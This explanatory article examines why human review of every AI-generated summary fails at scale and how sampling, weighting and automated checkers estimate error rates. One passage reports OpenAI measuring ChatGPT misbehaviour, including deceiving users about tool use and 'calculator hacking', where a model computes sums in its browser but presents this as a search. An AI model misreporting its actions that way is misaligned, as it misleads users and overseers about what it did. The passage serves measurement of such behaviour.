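# Publishing AI-generated content without checking each item: why full human review fails at scale and what partial controls achieve

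## What it means to publish text that nobody has read

Publishing AI-generated content without *full review* means releasing it without having a person check every item first. Some news sites do this with article summaries, search engines with the paragraph above the links, and phone makers with the line that condenses a stack of alerts. In all three cases, the text usually comes from a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text and then produces its own, one likely word after another. Newspaper readers have traditionally taken full review for granted. Companies that give it up rely on *partial controls*, which are measures that reduce the number of errors or reveal them without a person checking everything.

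### One alert, from newsroom to lock screen

In December 2024, an iPhone showed its owner a one-line summary of three BBC headlines. The parts about Syria and South Korea were accurate, but the first part read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom US police had arrested over the killing of an insurance executive, had not shot himself, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*.

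BBC journalists wrote the three stories and headlines behind the line, and an editor could have changed any of them before the alerts went out. When several alerts from one app pile up on a phone, Apple's software summarises them and puts the summary on top of the stack, as iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence Notification Summary on iOS and Mac* explains. The developer Simon Willison (2024) understood that a small language model on the phone itself writes the summary. If so, the false sentence was written on the owner's phone, and no editor at the BBC or Apple saw it before the owner did.

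People can catch errors before and after a summary is published. Apple's June 2026 account of its newest models describes in-house graders who score responses for truthfulness, among other things. They score responses to trial prompts, so they cannot check what the model will later write for users. Afterwards, the device's owner can open the story and notice the mismatch, or report the summary. For the larger models that run on its servers, Apple promises never to store user data or share it with anyone, including Apple itself. This protects privacy, but it also prevents anyone at the company from later reading a sample of what the models wrote for users.

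### One text for everybody, or one text each

A *shared summary* is an AI-written text that many readers see unchanged, such as bullet points above an article. A *personalised summary* is an AI-written text that a system generates for one person, and usually nobody else sees it. The iPhone line is a personalised summary. Its wording depends on which alerts were waiting, so two people with the same news app can get different summaries of the same morning's news.

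For anyone planning to check the text, the number of people who will read each item matters more than its topic or length. An editor who spends a minute on a shared summary has checked it for all its readers, while a personalised summary takes the same minute and has only one reader. Thousands of people may also see an error in a shared summary, and one of them may complain, whereas an error in a personalised digest is seen by one person, who may not know enough to doubt it.

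A search answer can look shared because many people ask the same question, but the system may write it afresh each time. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 100 queries to Google twice at the same moment, with device and location held constant. Of the sources that appeared in either result, the average share that appeared in both was 0.66 for AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google puts above its links, and 0.78 for the ordinary results. The wording seems to change along with the sources. When the researchers made cosmetic edits to queries, such as writing "what's" for "what is", the answers whose sources changed most also tended to change most in their text.

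AI-generated answers to the same query rarely repeat their wording from one day to another. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared successive answers to queries that came up again on a later date, and found identical text in 0.06% of the pairs where both searches produced an AI Overview. The queries were trending ones, so the news had often changed between searches, and two differently worded answers can agree on every fact. In some domains, though, the substance also changes. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) reports that when someone repeats a shopping query, the products common to both answers make up 42% of all the products recommended in AI Overviews and 18% in ChatGPT. Whether the answer named any product or brand at all changed much less.

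Much of this variation probably arises before the model starts writing. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put 10,000 queries to Reddit's AI search three times each and traced most of the differences to retrieval, the step in which the system picks the posts it will draw on. An editor who approves a search answer has therefore approved text that is similar, but not identical, to what the next person gets. A search answer has an audience like that of a shared summary, but reviewing it is more like reviewing a personalised one.

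### What counts as a fault

Counting errors requires a definition of an error, and at least three standards are in use. A text is *true* if it describes the world accurately, *faithful* if its source supports every claim, and *fit to publish* if it meets a newsroom's rules, which usually demand more than the other two standards.

Suppose a local paper runs this story: "Councillors voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library in March. A larger library will open across the road the same week." The reporter miscounted, and the vote was 8–3. The story also leaves out that the old building dates from 1931. Here are three possible summaries of the story.

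| Summary | True? | Faithful? | Fit to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm Street library, built in 1931, closes in March as a larger one opens opposite | Yes | No, the story gives no date | Not until someone confirms the date |
| Councillors vote 7–4 to replace Elm Street library with a larger one | No | Yes | No, though an editor with only the story to hand would pass it |
| Councillors vote to close Elm Street library | Yes | Yes | No, readers will think the area is losing its library |

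Researchers disagree most about cases like the library's date. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two rival tests. The faithfulness test marks an answer as hallucinated (containing invented content) if it makes at least one claim that the reference text does not support. The factual test marks it only if the reference contradicts a claim or a specific claim is false. A true addition such as "built in 1931" fails the first test and passes the second. Both tests assume the reference is right, so a summary that happened to correct the story's vote count to 8–3 would contradict the story and fail both.

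Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had already applied this distinction to one-sentence summaries of BBC articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). One system, given a story about the race for London mayor, correctly added that the election was in 2016, although the story did not mention the year. Another called Sadiq Khan a former mayor, although the story described him only as a likely candidate. Maynez and colleagues argued for tolerating true additions, while granting that the field had no consensus. They had a decent reason, since the opening sentences that BBC journalists wrote for these articles often contained true facts missing from the text below. A strict faithfulness rule would therefore reject a fair amount of good human work.

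The early evidence gives no stable figure for the share of unsupported additions that are true, so it offers no reliable way to convert one error rate into the other. Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of such additions were wrong. A year later, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) found that more than half of the unsupported names and similar entities were right. The first study counted any stretch of text and the second only entities, and the systems in both are long obsolete. The safest course is to use a separate word, *ungrounded*, for a text that its cited sources do not fully support, whether or not it is true.

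Newsroom standards add requirements that neither test covers. Under the toolkit *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, an answer should be accurate, supply the necessary context and keep opinion separate from fact. The BBC/EBU list of faults includes an over-confident tone. Some rules concern the process rather than the text. *Updates to generative AI standards*, from the American news agency the Associated Press, has a journalist at the agency edit an AI-made news summary as necessary before it goes to customers. Publishing an unread summary would break such a rule even if the summary were entirely accurate.

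### Rates, severity and exposure

An *error rate* is the share of items that fail a stated standard, so it has to be reported with that standard. Of the three library summaries, one is untrue, a different one is unfaithful, and none is fit to publish as it stands, so the error rate is one in three for truth, one in three for faithfulness, and three in three for fitness to publish.

An error rate also counts all faults equally, however harmful they are and however often they are seen. *Severity* is how much harm a fault can do to someone who believes it or to the person it concerns. A false report that a living man has shot himself is far more severe than a wrong construction date. *Exposure* is the number of times a faulty item is shown to someone. One bad shared summary on a popular page can have more exposure than thousands of bad personalised ones.

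An *automated checker* is a program, usually a second AI model, that accepts or rejects items before publication. Its *catch rate* is the share of faulty items that it rejects, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that it rejects by mistake. Say a system writes 1,000 summaries, of which 50 are faulty. A checker with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2% rejects 40 of the faulty summaries and 19 of the 950 sound ones. The system publishes the remaining 941, of which 10 are faulty. The *residual error rate*, the share of published items that are still faulty after all checks, is about 1.1%, compared with 5% without the checker.

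These rates also depend on the standard. When Valjakka and colleagues told AI judges to look for factual errors instead of unsupported claims, the judges in most pairings agreed better with human labels and leaned less towards false alarms. Rejecting the 1931 summary is a mistake by one standard and correct by the other.

### When the partial controls act

Before publication, a company can test the model on trial prompts, have people read a sample of the output, or run an automated checker on every item. If the company offers publishers an opt-out, they can also keep their articles from being used as source material.

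Others take effect when someone reads the text. An *origin label* tells the reader that AI made the text, and a *reliability warning* tells the reader that it may be wrong. One notice can do both. In *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*, the communication researcher Felix Simon gives the example of Rappler, a Filipino news site whose readers can create an article summary with a click. The notice there begins, "This is an AI generated summarisation, which may have errors." Readers may also be able to opt out. Apple's instructions for the Mac, for instance, show how to turn off notification summaries entirely or for individual apps.

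The remaining controls act after publication, and broadly, the later a control acts, the more of the work falls to the reader. A reader can send a *flag*, a report that an item is faulty. Staff or outside auditors can examine a sample of published items, if anyone kept them. The publisher can issue a correction, which makes sense for a shared summary but much less for a personalised one, whose only reader has probably moved on.

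### Checking the program instead of the text

Newsrooms had machine-written stories well before language models, and a simpler control was available for those stories. The best-known case is the Associated Press, whose reporters used to write about 300 earnings reports a quarter, short items on the profits and sales of American companies. Poynter (2014) reported on 30 June that the agency planned to produce up to 4,400 a quarter, using software from Automated Insights and figures from Zacks Investment Research. Later accounts put the output lower. White, in *Automated earnings stories multiply*, an AP announcement from early 2015, gives more than 3,000 a quarter, and *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold* cites a figure of 3,700 from Lou Ferrara, an AP vice president. These figures amount to a ten- or twelvefold increase.

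The AP did its checking during setup. Philana Patterson, the AP editor in charge, told White that testing had turned up "a fair number of errors" and that the agency and its suppliers had then worked to prevent them from recurring. After that, she said, almost all errors came from a wrong number at the start. She also said the automated stories had far fewer mistakes than those reporters used to write by hand, though she gave no count. Poynter (2015) noted that each story carried a notice that software had generated it, with a link to the data supplier's full report on the company.

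This could work because a template is finite. The simplest kind is a sentence with gaps, such as "[Company] reported a profit of [amount], [up/down] from a year earlier", plus rules that fill the gaps from a table and choose between fixed phrases. A template with twelve two-way choices can produce 4,096 combinations, but it is mostly enough for a tester to check the twenty-four phrases, the rules that select them, and a few combinations that might clash. People wrote and approved all the wording in advance, and fixing a rule corrects every later story that uses it.

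A language model has no such list of phrases for anyone to approve. Someone who reads a hundred of its summaries and finds them sound has learned something about the likely quality of the next one, but has not checked it. Engineers can set a model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, but this does not guarantee the same output each time. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, notes that this setting does not hold constant the search index, the retrieval or the versions of outside services, and cites an audit in which repeated runs at temperature zero still changed 9–28% of decisions. Even a model that always gave the same summary of the same article would write summaries of new articles that no tester had seen.

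AP's revised guidelines let journalists use AI for headlines and story summaries but still require a journalist to review all the output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). Simon argues that having a person validate every decision, as such rules require, "fundamentally undercuts the idea of speeding up or scaling various tasks".

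## Why checking every item becomes impossible

A rule that a journalist must review all AI output, like the AP's, is easy to follow while the output is small. How long it stays easy depends on a short calculation:

reviewers needed = items per day × minutes per check ÷ working minutes per reviewer

Suppose a news site publishes twenty shared summaries a day, and an editor takes four minutes to compare each one with its article. The checks take 80 minutes, about a fifth of a seven-hour working day. Now suppose the site also writes a personalised audio script every day for each of 100,000 listeners. At four minutes each, checking the scripts takes 400,000 minutes, which is a full day's work for about 950 people. If the service runs seven days a week and each reviewer works five, the site has to employ about 1,330 reviewers.

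If 50,000 people read a shared summary, a four-minute check works out to about five thousandths of a second of review time per reader. A personalised script has only one listener, so that person's script needs the full four minutes. With reviewers at $30 an hour, this adds $2 a day per listener, or about $60 a month. Working faster does not help much, because a team of ten would have to check each script in two and a half seconds.

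Four minutes is a modest allowance. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 of Google's AI Overviews into separate factual claims and found about 13 per answer, and the typical answer cited eight web pages. A reviewer with four minutes would have about 18 seconds to find each claim in those pages. Someone who already knows the material can go faster, and newsrooms count on this. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of four Norwegian newsrooms, found that all four require a person to approve AI-generated content before publication and to mark any exceptions clearly. The AI manager at one of them, the newspaper Dagbladet, said reporters were clearly instructed to know the story they put into the AI. Hundreds of reviewers hired to read other people's podcasts would start without that knowledge.

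The calculation also leaves out the time needed to fix scripts that fail. When Washington Post staff tested scripts for a personalised podcast, between 68% and 84% failed in each of three rounds, according to Semafor's *'Iterate through'*, although testers were told to fail a script when in doubt. If 68% of the 100,000 scripts in the example failed, and each took ten minutes to fix, the site would need about 2,570 people a day instead of 950.

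The Post released its podcast anyway. NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) reports that a note in the app advises listeners to "verify information" against the source material. This advice moves the work to the listeners without reducing it. If all 100,000 listeners in the example spent four minutes a day checking, together they would spend about 6,700 hours a day.

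### Answers that are due in seconds

A rich enough company could hire 950 reviewers, but for some products no number of reviewers would be enough. Search engine users expect an answer within seconds. If one reviewer takes four minutes to check an answer, the user waits at least four minutes, because extra staff shorten the queue but not the check. Splitting the claims in an AI Overview among thirteen people would still delay the answer by about twenty seconds, and all thirteen would have to be free at the moment of the search.

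Demand also comes in bursts. On 2 April 2026, a date that Xu and colleagues associate with the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission, their program submitted 1.9 times its usual number of trending queries to Google. An AI Overview appeared for 32.1% of them, compared with 13.7% over the whole study, so the program received about four and a half times as many AI answers as on an average day. A review desk staffed for the average would have fallen far behind just when many people wanted the news. The study counted queries, not the people typing them, so the peak in AI answers that people saw may have been higher or lower.

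Phone summaries are also hard to check because each new alert changes the stack that the software is summarising. By the time a reviewer had approved a line about three headlines, a fourth might have arrived.

### Text that the company cannot see

Reviewers need access to the text they check. Apple says in a privacy notice dated September 2026 that in many cases its models run entirely on the user's device, so no data has to leave it. It gives the example of the model that prioritizes notifications. Text generated this way exists only on the device, and Apple could review it only by first sending a copy elsewhere.

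Apple's staff cannot read what its larger models write on the company's servers either. According to the notice, the company may record the approximate size of a request and its response, which features the request used, and how long it took. An employee could tell from these records that a response was short and quick, but not whether it was true. If users agree to share analytics, Apple can also study general trends in the content, using methods meant to protect individuals. Those trends might reveal a problem with a feature, but they cannot stop a particular false sentence before its reader sees it.

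Apps from other companies can also use Apple's on-device model. According to a reply in the Apple developer forum thread *Apple's PCC + Foundation Models*, Apple does not log the model's inputs or outputs.

This barrier is a justified design choice. The same software summarises missed messages, so full review would require a stranger to read a family's messages before the family does. Apple could make an exception for news alerts, since the headlines are public, but the reviewer would still learn which news apps a person has and which alerts they have not yet opened.

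### The same question, a different answer

Search answers rarely repeat word for word, so an editor who approves one has not checked the next. The reader's device adds to the variation. When Grossman and colleagues sent the same query from a phone and a desktop computer, the sources in the two AI Overviews had an average overlap of 0.55, compared with 0.66 for two searches from the same kind of device. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, ChatGPT's product recommendations differed between two runs of a query about as much as they differed from those in Google's AI Overviews. An editor who approved one ChatGPT shopping answer would therefore know little more about the products in the next one than an editor who had approved a Google AI Overview.

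Accuracy can vary too. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times story, reports that Google may give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, traces some of this variation to the way computers add. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and would do the same after adding a second 4. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,000 + 8 to 1,010.

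A language model's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which numbers are added during the model's calculations, which slightly changes the results. Occasionally, this changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the text follows from that word.

Thinking Machines ran one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero, and the model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), up to the physicist's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, but a reviewer who had approved one text would not have read what followed in the other 79.

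The researchers then made the additions run in the same order every time, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, their better version of this method took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. A company can get repeatable output if it accepts slower or more expensive computing.

Repeatable output would still require identical input, and the input for a search answer includes the web pages the system has just retrieved. When Xu and colleagues compared answers to the same query on different dates, only 0.24% of the pairs cited exactly the same set of pages. A search company could instead store one answer, which an editor could check once, and show it to everyone who asks the same question. But the stored answer would go out of date, and rarely asked questions would get either no answer or one that nobody had read.

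### From error rates to numbers of errors

High volume also turns a small error rate into a large number of errors. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to a company statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025). That is about 570 million an hour. In a February 2026 test, the AI start-up Oumi found that 9% of AI Overviews were inaccurate. At that rate, 570 million AI Overviews an hour would include about 51 million wrong answers. TechSpot rounded the error rate up to one in ten and got more than 57 million.

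Both figures wrongly assume that every search shows an AI answer, as Ortiz points out in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Estimates of the real share have risen quickly. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) put it at 18%, based on 68,879 searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. By July 2026, Similarweb and Semrush, two companies that track search traffic, put it at about 43% and 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). Grossman and colleagues got 51.5% in December 2025, using 5,000 queries from a collection of real searches.

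| Share of searches with an AI answer | Basis | Wrong answers an hour, if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Assumption behind the headline figures | 51 million |
| 51.5% | Grossman and colleagues, December 2025 | 26 million |
| 48% | Semrush, July 2026 | 25 million |
| 43% | Similarweb, July 2026 | 22 million |
| 18% | Pew Research Center, March 2025 | 9 million |

Based on the more recent shares, the number is between 22 and 26 million. The New York Times wrote of "tens of millions" an hour, which is still accurate after the correction, but TechSpot's figure is more than double what it should be.

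The error rate is probably the weaker part of the calculation. Google objects that Oumi's test questions do not resemble what people search for. If the true rate were 3%, a share of 43% would give about 7 million wrong answers an hour. The search total is also uncertain because it is a minimum Google took from its January 2025 data.

A large error count reflects Google's size as well as the quality of its answers. Google's chief executive said in July 2025 that AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users, according to Ortiz. For two billion users, 22 million errors an hour is about eight per person per month. If 43% of searches show an AI answer, Google shows about 245 million an hour, so reducing errors to one an hour would require an error rate of one in 245 million. Checking every answer, at four minutes each, would take about 56 million reviewers a day.

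Shared summaries are also easier to clean up than personalised scripts. Suppose 5,000 people a day read each of the twenty summaries from the first example, giving 100,000 readings, as many as the scripts get. If 9% of the texts are faulty in both cases, people will read a faulty summary about 9,000 times a day, and a faulty script just as often. The faulty script readings come from 9,000 different texts, while the faulty summary readings come from about two, which an editor can look for in 80 minutes.

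### What a publisher can do to keep full review

A publisher can still avoid releasing unread text, for example by capping the volume. Ten reviewers can check 1,050 four-minute items in a seven-hour day, so the podcast could go to 1,050 listeners, and the other 98,950 would not receive it.

Google limits its volume much more loosely, by showing AI answers for only some searches. Xu and colleagues found an AI Overview for 7.5% of trending queries about politics and 26.6% of those about health. The wording of a query seems to matter at least as much as its topic. When Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress and each recent runner-up was known for, an AI Overview appeared 93.8% of the time.

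A limit like this reduces the number of errors but does not necessarily make the remaining answers more accurate. Xu and colleagues found no clear link across the 19 topics they studied between how often AI Overviews appeared and how many of their claims lacked support. A limit makes full review possible only if it reduces the volume to what staff can read, and Google's leaves far more than that.

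A publisher can also delay release to give reviewers more time, but the amount of work stays the same. Ten reviewers would need 95 days to review one day's 100,000 scripts, and by then another 95 batches would be waiting. A delay of an hour or two is acceptable for twenty shared summaries unless the news is urgent.

Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews for 4.8% of queries that had started trending within the past five days, and for 12.7% of older ones. They suggest that Google may be holding back answers while sources still disagree. They also report that, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview named Paul as the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a post from a satirical sports account said so. Waiting until the next day would have let the system use real results, but most people who wanted to know would have looked elsewhere by then.

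The most promising option is to *personalise by selection*, choosing for each person from texts that someone has already reviewed. Suppose an editor checks sixty story summaries a day, which takes four hours at four minutes each. If every listener then gets the eight stories that best match their interests, there are more than 2.5 billion possible sets of eight. All 100,000 listeners could have a different programme, and an editor would have checked every sentence in it. Adding a second version of each story, for listeners who need more background, would double the work to eight hours, slightly more than one person's day.

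Selection also avoids the other barriers. The texts are ready before anyone asks for them, so nobody has to wait, and they do not change between readers. Selection can also be private. Apple describes a method called Private Information Retrieval, which lets a phone fetch an item from a database without revealing to the server which item it fetched. Apple uses it for ready-made images that match phrases the user often types. A news publisher could use the same method for reviewed summaries, so that the editors would know every text in the database but not who received which.

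However, the system can only give people what someone has prepared, so it cannot answer a new question. For example, it cannot explain how a tax change affects a listener with two jobs and a mortgage unless an editor has approved a text about that. Approved texts can also mislead when combined. If a summary about an unnamed suspect comes right after one about a named politician, some listeners may connect the two. Editors can write rules against the most likely misleading combinations, much as AP's testers could check a few combinations of phrases, but they cannot listen to every programme.

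Full review can therefore work for a great deal of AI-written text, including a personalised morning briefing. It cannot work for products that promise each person a new text immediately or in private, because adding a reviewer would break that promise. Willison concluded from the Mangione alert that it is irresponsible to let a language model summarise headlines without human review. Apple could meet that standard and still reduce clutter on the lock screen by showing one of the three BBC headlines unchanged, with a note that two more were waiting.

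## What checking a sample can show about the rest

A company that cannot read every item can still read a few hundred and estimate how many of the others are faulty. Suppose a publisher picks 400 of yesterday's summaries at random, giving each the same chance of selection, and an editor finds 40 of them faulty. The best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but a different 400 would probably have given a slightly different figure. The usual *margin of error* for a random sample is

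margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of faulty items in the sample and n is the number checked. Here the margin is 0.029, or about 3 percentage points, so the *95% confidence interval* runs from about 7% to 13%. If the publisher drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The formula leaves out the total number of items because it hardly matters unless the sample covers a large part of them. With 1,000 summaries in all, 400 checks would give a margin of 2.3 points. With either 10,000 or 10 million, the margin would be 2.9 points. At four minutes each, 400 checks take one person just under four working days. Four reviewers could therefore measure the error rate daily at the podcast service that would need 950 reviewers a day to read every script.

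Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. Low error rates are also harder to estimate precisely. If 1% of the summaries are faulty, a sample of 400 will contain about four faulty ones, and the margin of one percentage point is as large as the error rate.

The publisher also has to decide whether to sample items or views. Meta's *Prevalence*, which explains how the company measures rule-breaking content on Facebook and Instagram, describes sampling views instead of posts, because one post may have a million views and another none. The choice also matters for summaries shared by many readers. If one of a site's twenty daily summaries is faulty, and it tops the home page and gets 40% of all readings, the error rate is 5% of summaries but 40% of readings. For personalised summaries, each written for one reader, the two measures are nearly the same.

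A sample also represents only the text it was drawn from. Meta's figures exclude private conversations on Messenger, and Apple cannot sample summaries that never leave the phone.

### When a sample turns up no faults

If all 400 summaries are sound, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong. A better approach is to ask how high the error rate could be without making a clean sample very unlikely. If the true rate is p, the chance that one random item is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives

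n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper limit on the error rate, is about 3/n after n checks without a fault. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that there was no risk.

For the 400 clean summaries, the limit is 0.75%. That may be good enough for minor errors, but not for severe ones like the Mangione alert. To show that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 items, a company would have to check about 300,000 items without finding one. The checks would take 20,000 hours and cost $600,000 at $30 an hour. Even then, if the company publishes 10 million items a day, there could still be up to 100 severe errors a day.

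The true number may be far lower, or even zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can overstate the frequency of unseen side effects. But even if severe errors occur just once in 300,000 items, the chance of finding none in 300,000 checks is only 37%. If the company finds one, it would need about 474,000 checks in total, without finding a second, to establish the same limit.

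Large companies also have trouble measuring rare failures from samples. Meta publishes only an upper limit for very rare violations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its test, based on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

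### Measuring errors and removing them

Suppose a company publishes a million items, of which 50,000 are faulty. Its staff check 1,000 at random, find about 50 faulty ones and fix them. They now know that the error rate is about 5%, give or take 1.4 points, but they have fixed only about 0.1% of the faulty items.

The sample reduces errors further only if the company acts on what it learned, such as by rewriting the model's instructions or switching the feature off. Factories have long had a rule that makes such action automatic. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) developed a way to keep defective batches from customers with as little inspection as possible. The inspector checks a sample from each batch and releases the batch if the sample contains few enough faults. Otherwise, the inspector holds the batch back and checks every item. Dodge and Romig (1941) published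 tables for choosing the sample size and the permitted number of faults in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, and credited the tables with important savings in the Bell telephone system.

The result depends on how often a bad batch slips through. If the inspector replaces every faulty item found, the *average outgoing quality*, which is the average share of faulty items after inspection, is

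AOQ = Pₐ × p × (N − n) ÷ N

N is the batch size, n the sample size, p the share of faulty items on arrival, and Pₐ the chance that the batch passes. Faulty items get out only if the batch passes, and only from the N − n unchecked items. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, gives an example in which a batch of 10,000 items passes if a sample of 52 contains no more than three faulty ones.

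| Faulty on arrival | Chance that the batch passes | Faulty after inspection, on average | Items checked per batch, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 1.0% | 70 |
| 3% | 93.0% | 2.8% | 753 |
| 6% | 62.0% | 3.7% | 3,836 |
| 12% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 8,854 |

On average, at most about 3.7% of items are still faulty after inspection, however bad the incoming batches are. Batches that arrive 12% faulty end up cleaner on average than those that arrive 3% faulty, because most of them fail the sample check and the inspector then checks every item. The method removes few faults if batches are consistently 3% faulty, since most of those batches pass. It also assumes that the inspector never misses a fault.

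This protection depends on holding the whole batch until the inspector has finished, so it cannot work for instant publication. A search engine sends out each answer before it generates the next, so by the time a sample fails, people have already read the rest. The company can still withdraw the model version that produced the failed answers, which protects later readers.

A newspaper that generates summaries for 10,000 archived articles could use the NIST plan unchanged, because the summaries can wait. The podcast service could also hold its overnight scripts while ten reviewers spend about 21 minutes on a sample of 52. If the sample failed, the service could not check all 100,000 scripts, but it could discard them and send everyone a programme that an editor had already approved. Batches that passed would keep nearly all their faults, so the service would have to allow for this when setting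 the permitted number of faults. At the failure rates in the Washington Post's tests, 68% or more, practically no batch would pass.

### Checking more of the risky items

Most items in a random sample are unlikely to cause harm. A publisher can check a larger share of summaries about crime, health or named people, provided it corrects for the uneven sampling when calculating the total.

Suppose a publisher has a million summaries, 100,000 of them on risky subjects, and 4% of the risky ones are faulty, compared with 0.2% of the rest. That makes 4,000 faulty summaries in the risky group and 1,800 in the other, or 0.58% overall. A random sample of 1,000 would find about six. If the publisher takes 500 from each group instead, it should find about 20 in the risky group and one in the other. Reporting 21 faults in 1,000, or 2.1%, would greatly overstate the error rate. The publisher can correct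 for this by multiplying the faults found in each group by the number of summaries each sampled item represents, which is 200 in the risky group and 1,800 in the other. This gives an estimated total of 20 × 200 + 1 × 1,800 = 5,800 faulty summaries.

The general rule is to count each fault found as 1 divided by its item's chance of being sampled. Every item therefore needs some chance of being sampled, including those that look harmless. If the publisher had checked only the risky group, no correction could have accounted for the other 1,800 faults.

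*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest checks a sample of posts each day to estimate how common policy violations are. The sampling program sets each post's chance of selection by multiplying its number of views by a risk score from the company's safety software. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, with the same number of checks.

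Finding more faults does not narrow the margin in proportion. In the example above, the weighted sample finds over three times as many faulty summaries as the random one, but its margin is only about a sixth smaller, because one fault more or less in the low-risk group changes the total by 1,800. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate weighting narrowed the interval by 46%, but extreme weighting made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in tests on computer code. When sampling had reached few of the known kinds of failure, the reweighted estimates were far too low, or far too high if a single rare failure appeared.

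Researchers also use weighting while a model is still writing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts many texts at once and periodically shifts effort to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the failure under study. The method adjusts the weights each time, so the final estimate still applies to the model's normal output.

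Another approach is to extrapolate from the riskiest items in a sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful response, even if it had not yet done so. They then used the ten riskiest queries to predict the risk of the worst query in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin for a publisher, but it could still distinguish one severe error a day from a thousand.

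These methods need a quick way to recognise a failure, which makes them harder to apply to news summaries. Jones and colleagues could look for particular words, and a program can run code to see if it works. Neither test can check a factual claim in a news summary, such as a claim that a man shot himself.

### When the model changes

A sample gives evidence only about the system that produced it. If a company replaces the model, changes its instructions or gives it a new search index, the error rate may change, so finding no errors in 300,000 checked items from the old version doesn't support an upper limit on the new version's error rate.

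In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as deceiving users about the use of tools. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, the rates of 11 of them changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Rates also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than they did between successive models, although OpenAI was adjusting the system's instructions during that time. A publisher should therefore keep sampling even if it has not changed the model.

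Williams and colleagues tried to estimate the new rates before release. They took real conversations with the old model, removed the last response and had the new model write a replacement. A search company could do much the same with last week's queries. OpenAI reports that the typical forecast across several releases was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does sums with its web browser but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

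Most of the simulation's largest errors arose because the test setup differed from the live system, and engineers can improve that setup. For now, the simulation is only slightly better than assuming no change. It gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 categories, though it did so for 8 of the 11 whose rates had changed substantially. Such a test can help a company decide whether to release a model, but the company still needs a new sample of live output afterwards.

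### Correcting an automated checker's count

Human checks are slow, so companies often have an AI model count the faults. Williams and colleagues did this, as does Pinterest. An automated checker can judge a million items, which makes the margin of error from sampling tiny, but it will repeat the same kinds of mistakes however many items it judges.

The checker in the first section, with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, rejected 59 of 1,000 summaries although only 50 were faulty, so its count would put the error rate at 5.9% instead of 5%. The *Rogan–Gladen formula*, which comes from medical screening, works backwards from the reported rate:

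true error rate = (share rejected − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

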